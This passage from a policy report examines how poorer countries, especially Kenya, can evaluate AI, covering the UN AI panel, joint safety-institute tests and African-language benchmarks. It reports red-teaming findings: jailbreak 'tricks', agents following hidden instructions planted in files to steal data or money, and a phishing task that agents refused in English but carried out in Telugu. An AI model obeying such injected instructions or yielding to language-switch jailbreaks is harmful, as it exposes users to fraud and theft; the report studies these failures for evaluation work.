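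Developing countries' priorities for the Panel lie mostly outside testing. Danish (2026), a programme officer at the South Centre, a policy research organisation that developing countries set up in Geneva, describes these priorities in a personal capacity in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*. Danish asks the Panel to assess AI's effects on developing economies, access to AI and the sharing of its benefits, and the confusing number of international forums that discuss its governance. For example, Danish wants the Panel to work out how much economic value companies extract from the Global South's data, and whether AI raises profits by making workers more productive or by replacing them.

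Some of these requests do not fit the Panel's mandate. The Panel is supposed to synthesise existing research, and it could not easily put a price on the extracted data without doing original research. Danish also wants it to advocate funding for developing countries to take part in international forums, which comes close to the kind of recommendation the co-chairs refuse to make. Other requests fit well. A map of the forums needs little new evidence and would help a small foreign ministry decide which meetings to attend. If the Panel does none of this, Oweke's theory predicts that the governments which most need a shared assessment will gradually lose interest in it.

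### Comparison with the climate panel

Journalists and diplomats often compare the UN Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988, but the two bodies give governments quite different roles.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments' part in choosing experts** | Nominate authors | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members from the Secretary-General's list |
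| **Governments' part in the text** | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Their nominees comment on drafts | None |
| **Time between main reports** | Six to seven years | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |

The IPCC's method is slow, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Bengio cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as a reason to give governments no say in the Panel's text.

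AI also changes too fast for the IPCC's timetable. If the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years, and a report that took that long to write would be out of date by the time it was published.

The IPCC's slow method gives every government a reason to employ officials or scientists who can follow a draft, because it needs them to review the draft properly. The UN Panel's method lacks this benefit for national capacity, since governments receive a finished report and can read it without employing anyone able to question it.

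It is harder to say whether writing for the IPCC has trained scientists in poorer countries. The IPCC reports that 44% of the 721 experts it selected for its sixth assessment came from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 37% for the fifth. Participation has widened, but these figures don't measure what the experts learned or whether they passed it on at home. Authors practise finding, judging and summarising studies, and make useful contacts. Those skills are useful to a government adviser, but running a climate model requires different ones.

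The same distinction applies to AI. A member of the UN Panel may learn a lot about how others evaluate models without running a single test. The Secretary-General chose the members for their outstanding expertise, so most needed little training to begin with. Even if each member trained a team at home, that would not reach the 156 UN member states with no national on the Panel. Bengio has said the Panel may set up a way to consult outside experts. Including junior researchers from countries without a member, and paying them for their time, could spread more skill than the 40 seats do.

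### What a synthesis leaves out

Neither the Panel nor the *International AI Safety Report* runs tests, so both are limited by the weaknesses of the research they summarise. Members from 37 countries are more likely to notice the shortage of evidence from poorer and non-English-speaking places, but they cannot fix it by summarising existing studies. The evidence on frontier models also depends heavily on what developers choose to share.

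The co-chairs made the same point at the launch. Bengio called for more research at universities and other organisations independent of the companies. Ressa wanted official statisticians and independent evaluators to have access to developers' data in a form that protects users' privacy. Both proposals would improve the next synthesis, but they depend on the kinds of money and access that are scarce according to the first two views.

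The two assessments also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the Panel's report cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its main claims about governance. These include the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Participants at the July expert meeting saw growing agreement about AI's risks across international forums, partly because of these two reports. Some of that agreement comes from one report relying on the other, so a ministry should not count them as independent confirmations.

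Annual reports go out of date quickly. The figures in the July report run to May 2026, so they will be a year old by the Dialogue of May 2027, which the next report will inform. Thematic briefs can fill part of the gap, but Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Findings about institutions will last longer than benchmark scores. For instance, the advice to test whole systems does not depend on which model is best.

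Governments also need people who can use the findings. The launch page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* had the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. Translating the rest would cost little, but it is harder to find an official who can turn a paragraph about AI agents into a contract clause.

The most serious limit is that a ministry cannot tell from a global finding whether its own system works. The UN Panel describes an AI programme in India that has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The programme succeeded with the support of an existing care network that treated patients. More generally, AI in health has brought measurable benefits where referrals, clinical staff and follow-up care were already in place. A health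 minister elsewhere can use this to decide what to check before buying a similar tool, but the Indian result does not show how many cases the tool would miss in that minister's clinics.

Kenya's health insurance model shows the same limit. An international report could have advised officials to ask whom the model's mistakes would harm and how people could challenge them, but only a test on Kenyan data could show that the model overcharged the poorest households.

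## Does joint testing pass on the ability to test?

A country can read a shared assessment without becoming any better at testing. Joint testing might help more, because the country's own staff do part of the evaluation. It also offers a way to compare the first two views, that countries mainly lack resources or that they lack control. If a participant mainly lacks resources, it can be expected to take on more of the work as it gains skill and equipment. If it lacks control, it may contribute more each time and still be unable to run an evaluation without the others.

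### The International Network

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments agreed to set up the International Network, and they launched it in San Francisco that November, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only one that is not rich. At the launch, members signed a mission statement and reviewed their first joint test, as Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*.

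*AI Safety Institutes* expressed the hope that such a network would build capacity in poorer countries by lending them experts and sharing tools. It also suggested that countries might divide the work by region or subject. These aims can conflict, because an institute that specialises in checking answers in its own language may never learn to run the test.

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and gave the network its present name. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. DSIT, the British department responsible, promised to focus on helping partners develop rigorous and practical ways of testing. The American institute hosted the meeting, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), says it will continue to advocate for American interests in the network. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute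 listed the same ten members. By then the network had met in Seoul and issued its first document on best practice. Adan and colleagues looked for further published exercises up to October 2026 and found none, so the evidence comes from three exercises.

### The pilot: three institutes and three different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The benchmarks covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages. At least two were already too easy to measure the model's ability well, but the institutes mainly wanted to know whether their results would match.

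The three teams' scores differed at first. In mathematics, the American team scored the model at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporean at 89.9%, although all three had shown it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After exchanging code and logs and reading the model's answers together, the teams found that their software differed in how it picked out the final answer and in how much it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Scores on the reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, even though no team had made a mistake. The main reason was that the teams had written different instructions for the model, and the American team had spent more time improving its own.

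A government that received only Singapore's first mathematics score could not have known it was six points too low. The three institutes found the problem because each had run the test. The other members gave input and discussed the findings, which is useful but teaches less about why a score might be wrong.

The American team ran the language benchmark alone, and Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in the analysis. The model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Kiswahili. Members concluded that native speakers could make such tests more balanced, and the next exercise relied heavily on native speakers.

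### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore and Japan led a test of whether models' safeguards hold in different languages, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The full set had 699 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Members translated the prompts from English into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 translations, though some languages received only part of the set. Singapore ran them all on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using its free testing platform, Moonshot. A third model judged the responses, and people who knew the languages checked its judgments.

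On average, the human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but never by more than about 15 points. Tricks were the most successful kind of attack. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them.

In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category. That gap would matter to a Kenyan ministry choosing between them, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which, since members wanted to improve their methods, not to rate products. The ministry would have to run the test again to learn which model scored higher.

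Britain led a cybersecurity strand in the same exercise. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on 13,000 prompts from a French government benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated test material. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for this strand but reports that agreeing on instructions and software beforehand saved time later.

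The saving also reduces how much participants learn. If one institute runs everything in one format, they see fewer of the discrepancies that taught the pilot's three teams to find their errors. Australia and Japan avoided part of this problem by rerunning the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves.

### July 2025: agents

Every member except the United States took part in the exercise on AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest exercise the network has run. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led the cybersecurity tests.

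In Singapore's strand, each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as one for reading files. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. In a third group, the request was vague and easy to mishandle, for example by emailing the wrong person. The strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which meant translating about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools. Two agents each attempted every task once.

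The larger agent, a closed model, passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller, open-weight one passed between 14% and 35%. These rates measure competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not carry it out. In English, technical failures spoiled about 30% of the innocent tasks. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. When users were innocent, both agents did better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian annotators suspected that the agents were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. The annotators expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

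Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the simulated tools for them. The other tasks came from public benchmarks. One of Kenya's tasks exposed a failure that nobody would have seen otherwise. In that task, the user tells the agent to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and send a customer a fake link for changing a mobile money PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu.

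In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on 79 generally easier tasks from the Intercode benchmark. One model succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, and the other in about 57% and 8%. Doubling the amount of text the models could process made almost no difference. Some failures were the testers' fault. For example, a wrong file name in one task caused four of ten attempts to fail.

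Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse what the models had done, which is good training because the pilot's teams found their errors in much the same way. The published report is also inconsistent. In its detailed results, one model's accuracy falls as testers increase the randomness of its output, but in its closing advice the other model's does. Access to the underlying data therefore matters too, since someone who can rerun the test can find out which is right.

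### How well AI models scored the agents

Checking every step an agent takes is slow, so Singapore also had two AI models judge the results. Across languages, the larger model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. The institutes reported the following rates for individual languages, though Japan presented its results in a different form.

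| Language | Institute reporting | Larger judge (fraud / leaks) | Smaller judge (fraud / leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Australia | 12% / 20% | 16% / 34% |
| French | France | 10% / 20% | 14% / 34% |
| Korean | South Korea | 9% / 25% | 16% / 28% |
| Farsi | Canada | 22% overall | 27% overall |
| Hindi | Singapore | 27% / 25% | 44% / 52% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 30% / 45% | 38% / 45% |
| Telugu | Canada | 35–40% overall | 35–40% overall |
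| Mandarin | Australia | 34% / 52% | 45% / 65% |

The Mandarin rates are the highest, but Australia seems to have counted cases that its annotators could not mark as a pass or a fail. The network's overall figures leave these cases out.

Both judges did very poorly on the Kiswahili leak tasks. Kenya's annotators passed about 38% of these tasks, so a rule that failed every answer would have disagreed with them about 38% of the time, less often than either judge did. The judges were usually too lenient. They sometimes passed an agent that had started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, and they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent.

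In February, the judge had disagreed with Kenya's annotators on no more than 5% of Kiswahili responses. An agent's actions are harder to assess than a written reply, but the method had also changed. After the February exercise, participants asked for the judges' verdicts to be kept off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing annotators. The earlier annotators may therefore have agreed with the judge partly because they had seen its verdict. Neither exercise measured how often two people would disagree about the same task, so some of the gap may also be human error.

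Adan and colleagues observe that the scoring tools worked worst in the languages of the participants with the least control over those tools. They concede that the unequal control may not have caused the errors. The pattern also has exceptions. Singapore, which led the strand, annotated the Hindi results, and no Indian institute took part. In February, the judge was least reliable in Japanese, although Japan co-led that exercise and ran some of the tests. A shortage of training data explains the poor scoring in Telugu and Kiswahili at least as well as unequal control does.

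### Who did what

Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in each exercise. They have 29 records, because the United States missed the last exercise. Seven contain no information about roles, since the pilot's report names only the three leading institutes, so the comparison uses the other 22. In the table, "contributed" means that an institute translated, annotated, analysed or supplied test material, with no record that it ran a model.

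| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
| United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Contributed | Absent |
| Japan | Unknown | Led, ran own tests | Contributed |
| Australia | Unknown | Ran own tests | Ran own tests |
| France | Unknown | Contributed | Ran own tests |
| South Korea | Unknown | Contributed | Ran own tests |
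| EU AI Office | Unknown | Contributed | Ran own tests |
| Canada | Unknown | Contributed | Contributed |
| Kenya | Unknown | Contributed | Contributed |

The institutes that led the joint exercises also ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. Kenya's role grew from annotating and analysing Kiswahili responses to writing new tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Four institutes that did not lead the agent exercise contributed substantially to its design, and Kenya was the only one of the four that ran no models.

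Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running models either. Since Canada is rich, they conclude that national income alone does not explain who runs the tests. However, Seah and colleagues describe a small Canadian test that the coding did not include. The Canadian team put harmful prompts in Farsi and Telugu through Granite Guardian, a model that classifies prompts as harmful or safe, which caught at least 96% of them. This was a side experiment on a small model, but the team ran it itself. If it counts, Kenya is the only member with no documented model run, and income could explain who runs the tests. One country is not enough to settle the question either way.

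The changes between February and July 2025 are more informative. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office all went from contributing to running their own tests. France ran the whole benchmark on a model it hosted itself. South Korea tested six more open-weight models and ran the larger agent five times at each of eleven levels of randomness. Being outside the leading group did not prevent these institutes from running models, which counts against the strongest version of the control view.

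These institutes may have had the staff and computers to run tests all along, so the fact that they ran them doesn't show that the network taught them how. Australia, which ran tests in both 2025 exercises, drew on researchers from five outside organisations, including the national science agency's Data61 and a university AI institute, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Public records don't show that Kenya's institute has any dedicated computing power. A lack of resources would be a simple explanation for why it was the only institute that designed tasks without running them.

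### Apprenticeship or dependence

Kenya's progress looks like a normal apprenticeship. Within five months, its team went from checking a model's responses to writing tasks, building simulated tools and helping to analyse hacking attempts. These are sensible things for a new team to learn before it takes responsibility for a whole evaluation. The same four Kenyans co-wrote both reports, so the people who gained experience in February could use it in July.

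But Kenya still had only four authors. Adan and colleagues estimate that the number of British authors rose from 4 to 11, Australian from 7 to 14 and Canadian from 4 to 9. If two of Kenya's four left for better-paid jobs, the institute could lose half of what it had learned. People who learn through joint testing also need further exercises to work on, and the network published no new exercise in the fifteen months after July 2025. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network has refocused on the science behind evaluation. Helping to write guidance may be valuable, but it gives Kenya no chance to run a model.

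An institute that does not run models must persuade someone else to act on its criticism of a test. The best evidence of this dependence concerns the AI judges. France thought the judges' instructions were badly designed because they asked the judges to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. It wrote new instructions and tried them in a full run. Kenya found that the judges were unreliable in Kiswahili and recommended adjusting them for the language, but there is no record that it could make the change and test it.

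Participants did have some influence over the method. Besides moving the judges' verdicts, Singapore used lessons from February to add a second judge and ask annotators to record more about the quality of each answer. Kenya might also be able to solve its problem with a modest computing budget, which would let it adjust an open-weight judge itself. The exercises up to July 2025 look more like apprenticeship than dependence. The long gap since then makes dependence more plausible, because Kenya has had no published opportunity to take the next step with the network.

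The published reports do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. They may have asked to run models and been refused, or they may have agreed that their time was better spent on languages that others could not read. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how they divided the work, which should help settle this. Even if Kenya did choose its role, it may not have been able to do the rest of the work.

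The clearest test would be for a participant to repeat an exercise alone, and the February language exercise is the best candidate. Both models are named and open-weight, the prompts are in Moonshot's public repository, and the software is free. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, is less than half the size of Meditron-70B, which Digital Umuganda ran on two chips. Kenya already has people who can score the answers, and the two models would produce at most about 1,400 in Kiswahili. The agent exercise would be harder to repeat exactly, because Seah and colleagues do not name the models and Kenya may not have the right to reuse the tasks.

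Kenya's institute would have to choose the settings, run the models, score the answers and publish the result without Singapore's help. Its scores would probably differ from the originals at first, as the three experienced institutes' scores differed from one another in the pilot. If the Kenyan team could find out why, it would have shown that it can evaluate a model independently. If it could not complete the test because it lacked chips or staff time, that would support the resource view, while a refusal of permission or access would support the control view.

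## Do tests made elsewhere hold in other languages and places?

Test results from London or San Francisco often don't hold in Nairobi, which is one reason for Kenya to run its own tests. A model may answer less accurately in Kiswahili than in English, and its safeguards may stop fewer harmful requests. A test may also cover the wrong subject. For example, a fraud test built around credit cards misses much of what worries a regulator in East Africa, where many people keep and send money through accounts on their phones.

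Adan and colleagues distinguish technical adequacy from contextual validity. A test is technically adequate if it is rigorous and large enough for its purpose, and contextually valid if it fits the setting it is supposed to inform. If an American bank tested a model on 10,000 carefully checked questions about card fraud, a Kenyan regulator would learn little about mobile money from the result. Twenty questions about mobile money that a Nairobi fraud officer wrote in an afternoon would be relevant to the regulator but too few to compare two models.

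### Accuracy in African languages

For *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) had professional translators put English test questions into 17 African languages. The questions are school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions on subjects such as geography and international law, and pairs of sentences for which the model must decide whether the first implies or contradicts the second. For *Uhura*, Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) used the same approach in six languages, translating science questions from school exams for 8- to 13-year-olds and about 800 questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions about health, law, finance and politics. *AfroBench* covers 64 languages but reuses IrokoBench's questions and Uhura's science questions, so the three benchmarks are not independent evidence.

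All three found large gaps in the models of 2024 and early 2025. The scores below are percentages or averages on a 100-point scale.

| Test | Model | English | African languages, average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IrokoBench | GPT-4o | 86.9 | 59.0 | 27.9 |
| AfroBench, short version | GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| AfroBench, short version | GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Uhura, science | GPT-4o | 94.9 | 77.0 | 17.9 |
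| Uhura, science | o1-preview | 99.5 | 92.4 | 7.1 |
| Uhura, misconceptions | GPT-4o | 80.4 | 58.1 | 22.3 |
| Uhura, misconceptions | o1-preview | 82.5 | 69.3 | 13.2 |

The averages hide large differences between languages. On IrokoBench's multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, GPT-4o scored 77% in Kiswahili but 34% in Ewe. In AfroBench, Ojo and colleagues found that scores broadly follow the amount of text available online, which they put at 2.4 gigabytes for Kiswahili and five megabytes for Wolof. Their evidence is limited for many languages, since 60% of AfroBench's languages appear in fewer than five of its datasets.

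Some gaps narrowed very quickly. On Uhura's science questions in Hausa, GPT-4 scored 25%, no better than guessing, and o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, scored 91%. On AfroBench, the gap shrank by five points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but four of those points came from a lower score in English.

Formatting problems can also distort such comparisons. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 11% for a Llama 4 model on four-option questions in English. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the scoring software probably failed to read many of the model's answers.

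The best models of late 2026 have almost closed the gap between English and other languages on multiple-choice questions, at least in the languages that developers report. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each model's score on a translated general knowledge test as a percentage of its score in English. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. An earlier version of the page listed 78.9% in Yoruba for Claude Opus 4, but that test used a different translation and different settings. Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, which make up to 1.7% of the total for some scores. The remaining difference in Yoruba is therefore too small to interpret.

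Smaller models still do worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches only 87.0% in Yoruba, and a health programme that pays for every message may well choose a small model. The problem is less severe in some other regions. Haiku reaches 95.4% in Bengali and 96.6% in Hindi, and Azime and colleagues report that African languages had the lowest average among eight regional groups for all three models they compared.

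AI agents have more chances to fail than models that only answer questions. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compared agents in English and ten other languages, giving each agent three attempts at a task. When a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, the gap between English and the other languages was 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4 for a small open-weight Qwen model. When all three attempts had to succeed, Claude's gap rose to 17.5 points. The stricter measure matters more for tasks such as paying bills, where people need an agent to succeed every time.

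Speech is harder still for open-weight models. *Afri-MCQA* is a set of questions that native speakers of 15 African languages wrote about their cultures. When the questions were spoken, Gemini identified the African language 96% of the time, while two Qwen models did so 2% and 4% of the time, according to MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa*. The open-weight models also got at least 85% of words wrong when transcribing the recordings. Local work can close this gap, since the Ugandan team that adapted Whisper cut the model's error rate in Kinyarwanda to 7%.

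### Safeguards in African languages

The International Network's February 2025 exercise found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, including several from 2026. On average, the models refused 78% of harmful requests in English and 63% in six African languages.

That drop came with only a small rise in harmful help. The models complied with 15.8% of the requests in English and 17.2% in the African languages. Answers that missed the point rose much more, from 6% to 20%, apparently because the models had not understood the requests. An evaluator who counted only refusals would conclude that safeguards fail badly in these languages, while counting only harmful answers would suggest that almost nothing changes. Evaluators also need to count misunderstood requests, because a model that fails to understand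 a harmful request may comply once its language skills improve.

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and a few refused almost as often in African languages as in English. Akinode and colleagues also compared direct translations of an American test with versions that native speakers had adapted to African institutions and places. The adapted requests drew fewer refusals, even in English. A ministry in an English-speaking country therefore cannot assume that American safety results apply there.

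### Questions that fit the place

The questions in an American test are still American after translation. Adelani and colleagues avoided most technical subjects because African schools often teach them only in English or French, which makes the vocabulary very hard to translate. They did keep microeconomics, on which GPT-4o scored 19% in Wolof, worse than guessing. But a student in Dakar who learns economics in French would probably ask about it in French, so the score is a poor guide to how useful the model would be to that student, even if every translation is correct.

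In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's language skills from its knowledge of a country. Native speakers of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate, and translated them into English. The team then wrote matching questions about the United Kingdom and the United States in all five languages and tested eight models on the full set.

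The country a question was about affected scores more than the language used. In English, the models answered about half of the British and American questions correctly but only 20% of the Nigerian ones. Switching from English to Yoruba lowered the score on the Nigerian questions by another nine points. The three strongest models scored between 66% and 79% on Britain and America, yet no model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. Asking for answers in English instead of the Nigerian languages made almost no difference, which suggests the models lacked the facts.

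Even a test about the right continent can miss a model's weakness if it covers too few subjects. Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about all 54 African countries, and it scored 98% on politics, 96% on culture and 26% on statistics. A health ministry that had seen only the politics and culture scores might have trusted the model with its vaccination figures.

The Nigerian result has limits. Of the 100 questions, 81 draw on a single survey report published in 2025, and some of the models may have been trained before it came out. Afolabi and colleagues reply that models did just as badly on the 2006 census, but only three questions concern that census. The test also measures only what a model recalls from training. A ministry could give the model its official tables to consult, the remedy the researchers favour, but it would then need to test how well the model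 reads them.

The harms worth testing for also differ between places. Segun and colleagues describe how altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions. An evaluator has to know which groups such a clip targets to judge whether it is dangerous. One Yoruba tweet in AfroBench insults the Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest ethnic groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro classed it as ordinary abuse, and classed it as hate speech only when it was given five labelled examples. Kenya's mobile money task in the agent exercise also came from people who knew how a local fraud works.

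### How to build a local test set

An evaluator first has to decide whether to translate existing questions or write new ones. Translation is cheap. Adelani and colleagues paid $356 in Nigeria and $550 in South Africa to translate 1,020 sentence pairs, or about 35 to 54 cents each. Translation also keeps the questions the same, so the evaluator can compare scores across languages. But translated sentences often sound unnatural, and some questions make no sense in another culture. Uhura's translators could skip or flag such questions, so its misconceptions test has 778 questions in Zulu and 809 in Yoruba.

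Questions written from scratch fit the place better than translated ones, but their results are harder to compare with those from other places. NaijaFacts partly avoided this problem by translating from Nigerian languages into English, the reverse of the usual direction. Its writers had to find an official source for every answer, which takes longer than translating answers that have already been checked.

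A second fluent speaker should then review each item. IrokoBench's translators were paid only after a coordinator for their language had corrected weak translations. Adelani and colleagues also ran software that estimates translation quality. It scored most languages between 0.7 and 1, but Lingala, Twi and Wolof scored around 0.5. Those low scores may not mean the translations were bad, because the software's underlying model had not been trained on the three languages. Rejecting every low-scoring translation could therefore discard good work in the languages that most need it.

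If the answers are more complicated than a number or a letter, people have to label them, following written instructions with examples. TukaBench had three native speakers label each response and used the majority label, leaving out responses on which all three disagreed.

The evaluator also has to check how much more often annotators agree than they would by chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of answers as safe. Even if they chose those answers at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, their agreement is only about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect. This fraction, called Cohen's kappa, is (85 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.17. A value this low usually means that the instructions are unclear or that the annotators understand the harm differently, so the evaluator should talk to them before collecting more labels.

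An automated scorer needs the same check in every language. Akinode and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with the native speakers' majority view on 80% of responses in Swahili but only 57% to 61% in Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba. Two newer models, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, averaged 68% to 70% agreement across six languages, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1. The agent exercise had the same problem in Kiswahili. An evaluator can have people label a few hundred answers, compare the scorer's labels with theirs, and keep using people to score any language in which the scorer does badly.

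Using several automated scorers helps if they make different mistakes. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, from the mobile phone industry's trade body GSMA, used several to assess more than 42,000 test prompts from 320 participants. The organisers also removed near-duplicates, which could have inflated the results. But scoring models that were all trained on little Yoruba may make the same mistakes, so people still need to label a sample.

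Finally, the evaluator has to decide how much to publish. IrokoBench, Uhura, NaijaFacts and TukaBench are public or intended to be, which lets others check and extend them but also lets developers train on the questions. One compromise is to publish half the questions and keep the other half private. If a new model does much better on the published half, it may have memorised the answers.

### How many questions a comparison needs

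If a model answers 160 of 200 English questions correctly, it scores 80%, but another 200 questions on the same subject would probably give a slightly different score. This variation is usually measured by the standard error, which here is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or about 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way, so the model's accuracy on all such questions could plausibly be between 74.5% and 85.5%.

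Now suppose the model answers 152 of 200 questions correctly in Kiswahili, or 76%. The evaluator cannot treat the 4-point gap as real, because the margin of error for the difference between the two scores is about 8 points. Halving the margins takes four times as many questions. The margins for scores near 80% are as follows.

| Questions in each language | Margin for one score | Margin for the gap between two languages |
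|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.8 points | ±11.1 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | ±7.8 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points | ±5.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | ±3.5 points |

These sizes are realistic. AfroBench's main topic classification test has 204 items in each language, IrokoBench's multiple-choice test has 500, and NaijaFacts has 100. GPT-5.6 scored 31% on NaijaFacts' Nigerian questions in Igbo and 28% in English, a difference too small to show that it knows more about Nigeria in Igbo. The large gaps between countries in the same test are much too big to be sampling noise, although the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives when most questions come from one report.

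An evaluator who asks the same 200 questions in both languages can learn more from the results by looking at the questions the model got right in only one language. If the model answered ten correctly only in English and two only in Kiswahili, the 4-point gap would be fairly good evidence of a difference, because chance would produce such a lopsided split only about 4% of the time. If the numbers were 28 and 20, the gap would be the same but could easily be luck. An evaluator who compares 20 languages this way should still expect about one false alarm.

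### When a result from elsewhere does hold

Part of the measured gap may come from the tests. Adan and colleagues raise this concern about AfroBench, which adapted many of its tasks from English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* supports the concern, because two agents from different model families had about the same drop in scores when they worked from weaker translations. A ministry that saw only those scores could blame a model for translation errors.

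*Afri-MCQA* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 13.4 and 10.5 points outside English on two of IrokoBench's translated tests, but only 2.4 points on questions that native speakers wrote. Translation may explain the difference, though the native speakers' questions also come with pictures, which may help a model in any language. Bad translation into African languages cannot explain the gap between Nigeria and Britain in NaijaFacts, which was just as visible in English.

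Better models close many of the real gaps, but adding other software to an existing model can sometimes close them sooner. In 2024, Adelani and colleagues used software to translate the IrokoBench questions into English before giving them to Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model. Its average score rose from 37 to 48. The same step lowered GPT-4o's score from 59 to 50, because GPT-4o handled the original languages better than the translation software did. A hospital should therefore test the combination of model and translation software it plans to use, and test again when either changes.

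But the claim that the gap has closed rests on a small number of widely spoken languages. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and Azime and colleagues considered only 58 of them ready to be ranked for safety testing, putting the rest in their lowest category because a standard translation benchmark does not include them. Models probably do worst in many of these languages, but nobody has a test that would show whether they do.

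Supporters of shared assessment point out that some dangerous capabilities hardly depend on place. A criminal who wants a model's help to attack Kenya's power grid can write to it in English, so Kenya could reasonably rely on a trustworthy foreign test of that capability and would gain little by repeating it in Kiswahili. Safeguards do need testing in Kiswahili, because anyone in the world could use the language to try to get around them. British evaluators therefore have their own reasons to want such tests, and they need Kiswahili speakers to do them well.

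## What should a new national body test first?

Kenya can rely on a good British test of whether a new model would help a hacker, but nobody in Britain will check what Kenya's health insurance model charges poor households. A state with a small budget has to decide how much to spend on testing new models and how much on checking the systems used at home.

Suppose a government has $2 million a year, about what India first set aside for AI trust and safety. The American institute costs five times as much and can also call on intelligence agencies. That budget goes much further in testing deployed systems. In the Rwandan health worker study, the clinicians' answers and the doctors' scoring of five models cost roughly $70,000 to $80,000. A body that spent half its budget on salaries and offices could pay for about a dozen tests of that size each year, or somewhat fewer after paying to collect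 and translate the questions.

### The case for frontier models

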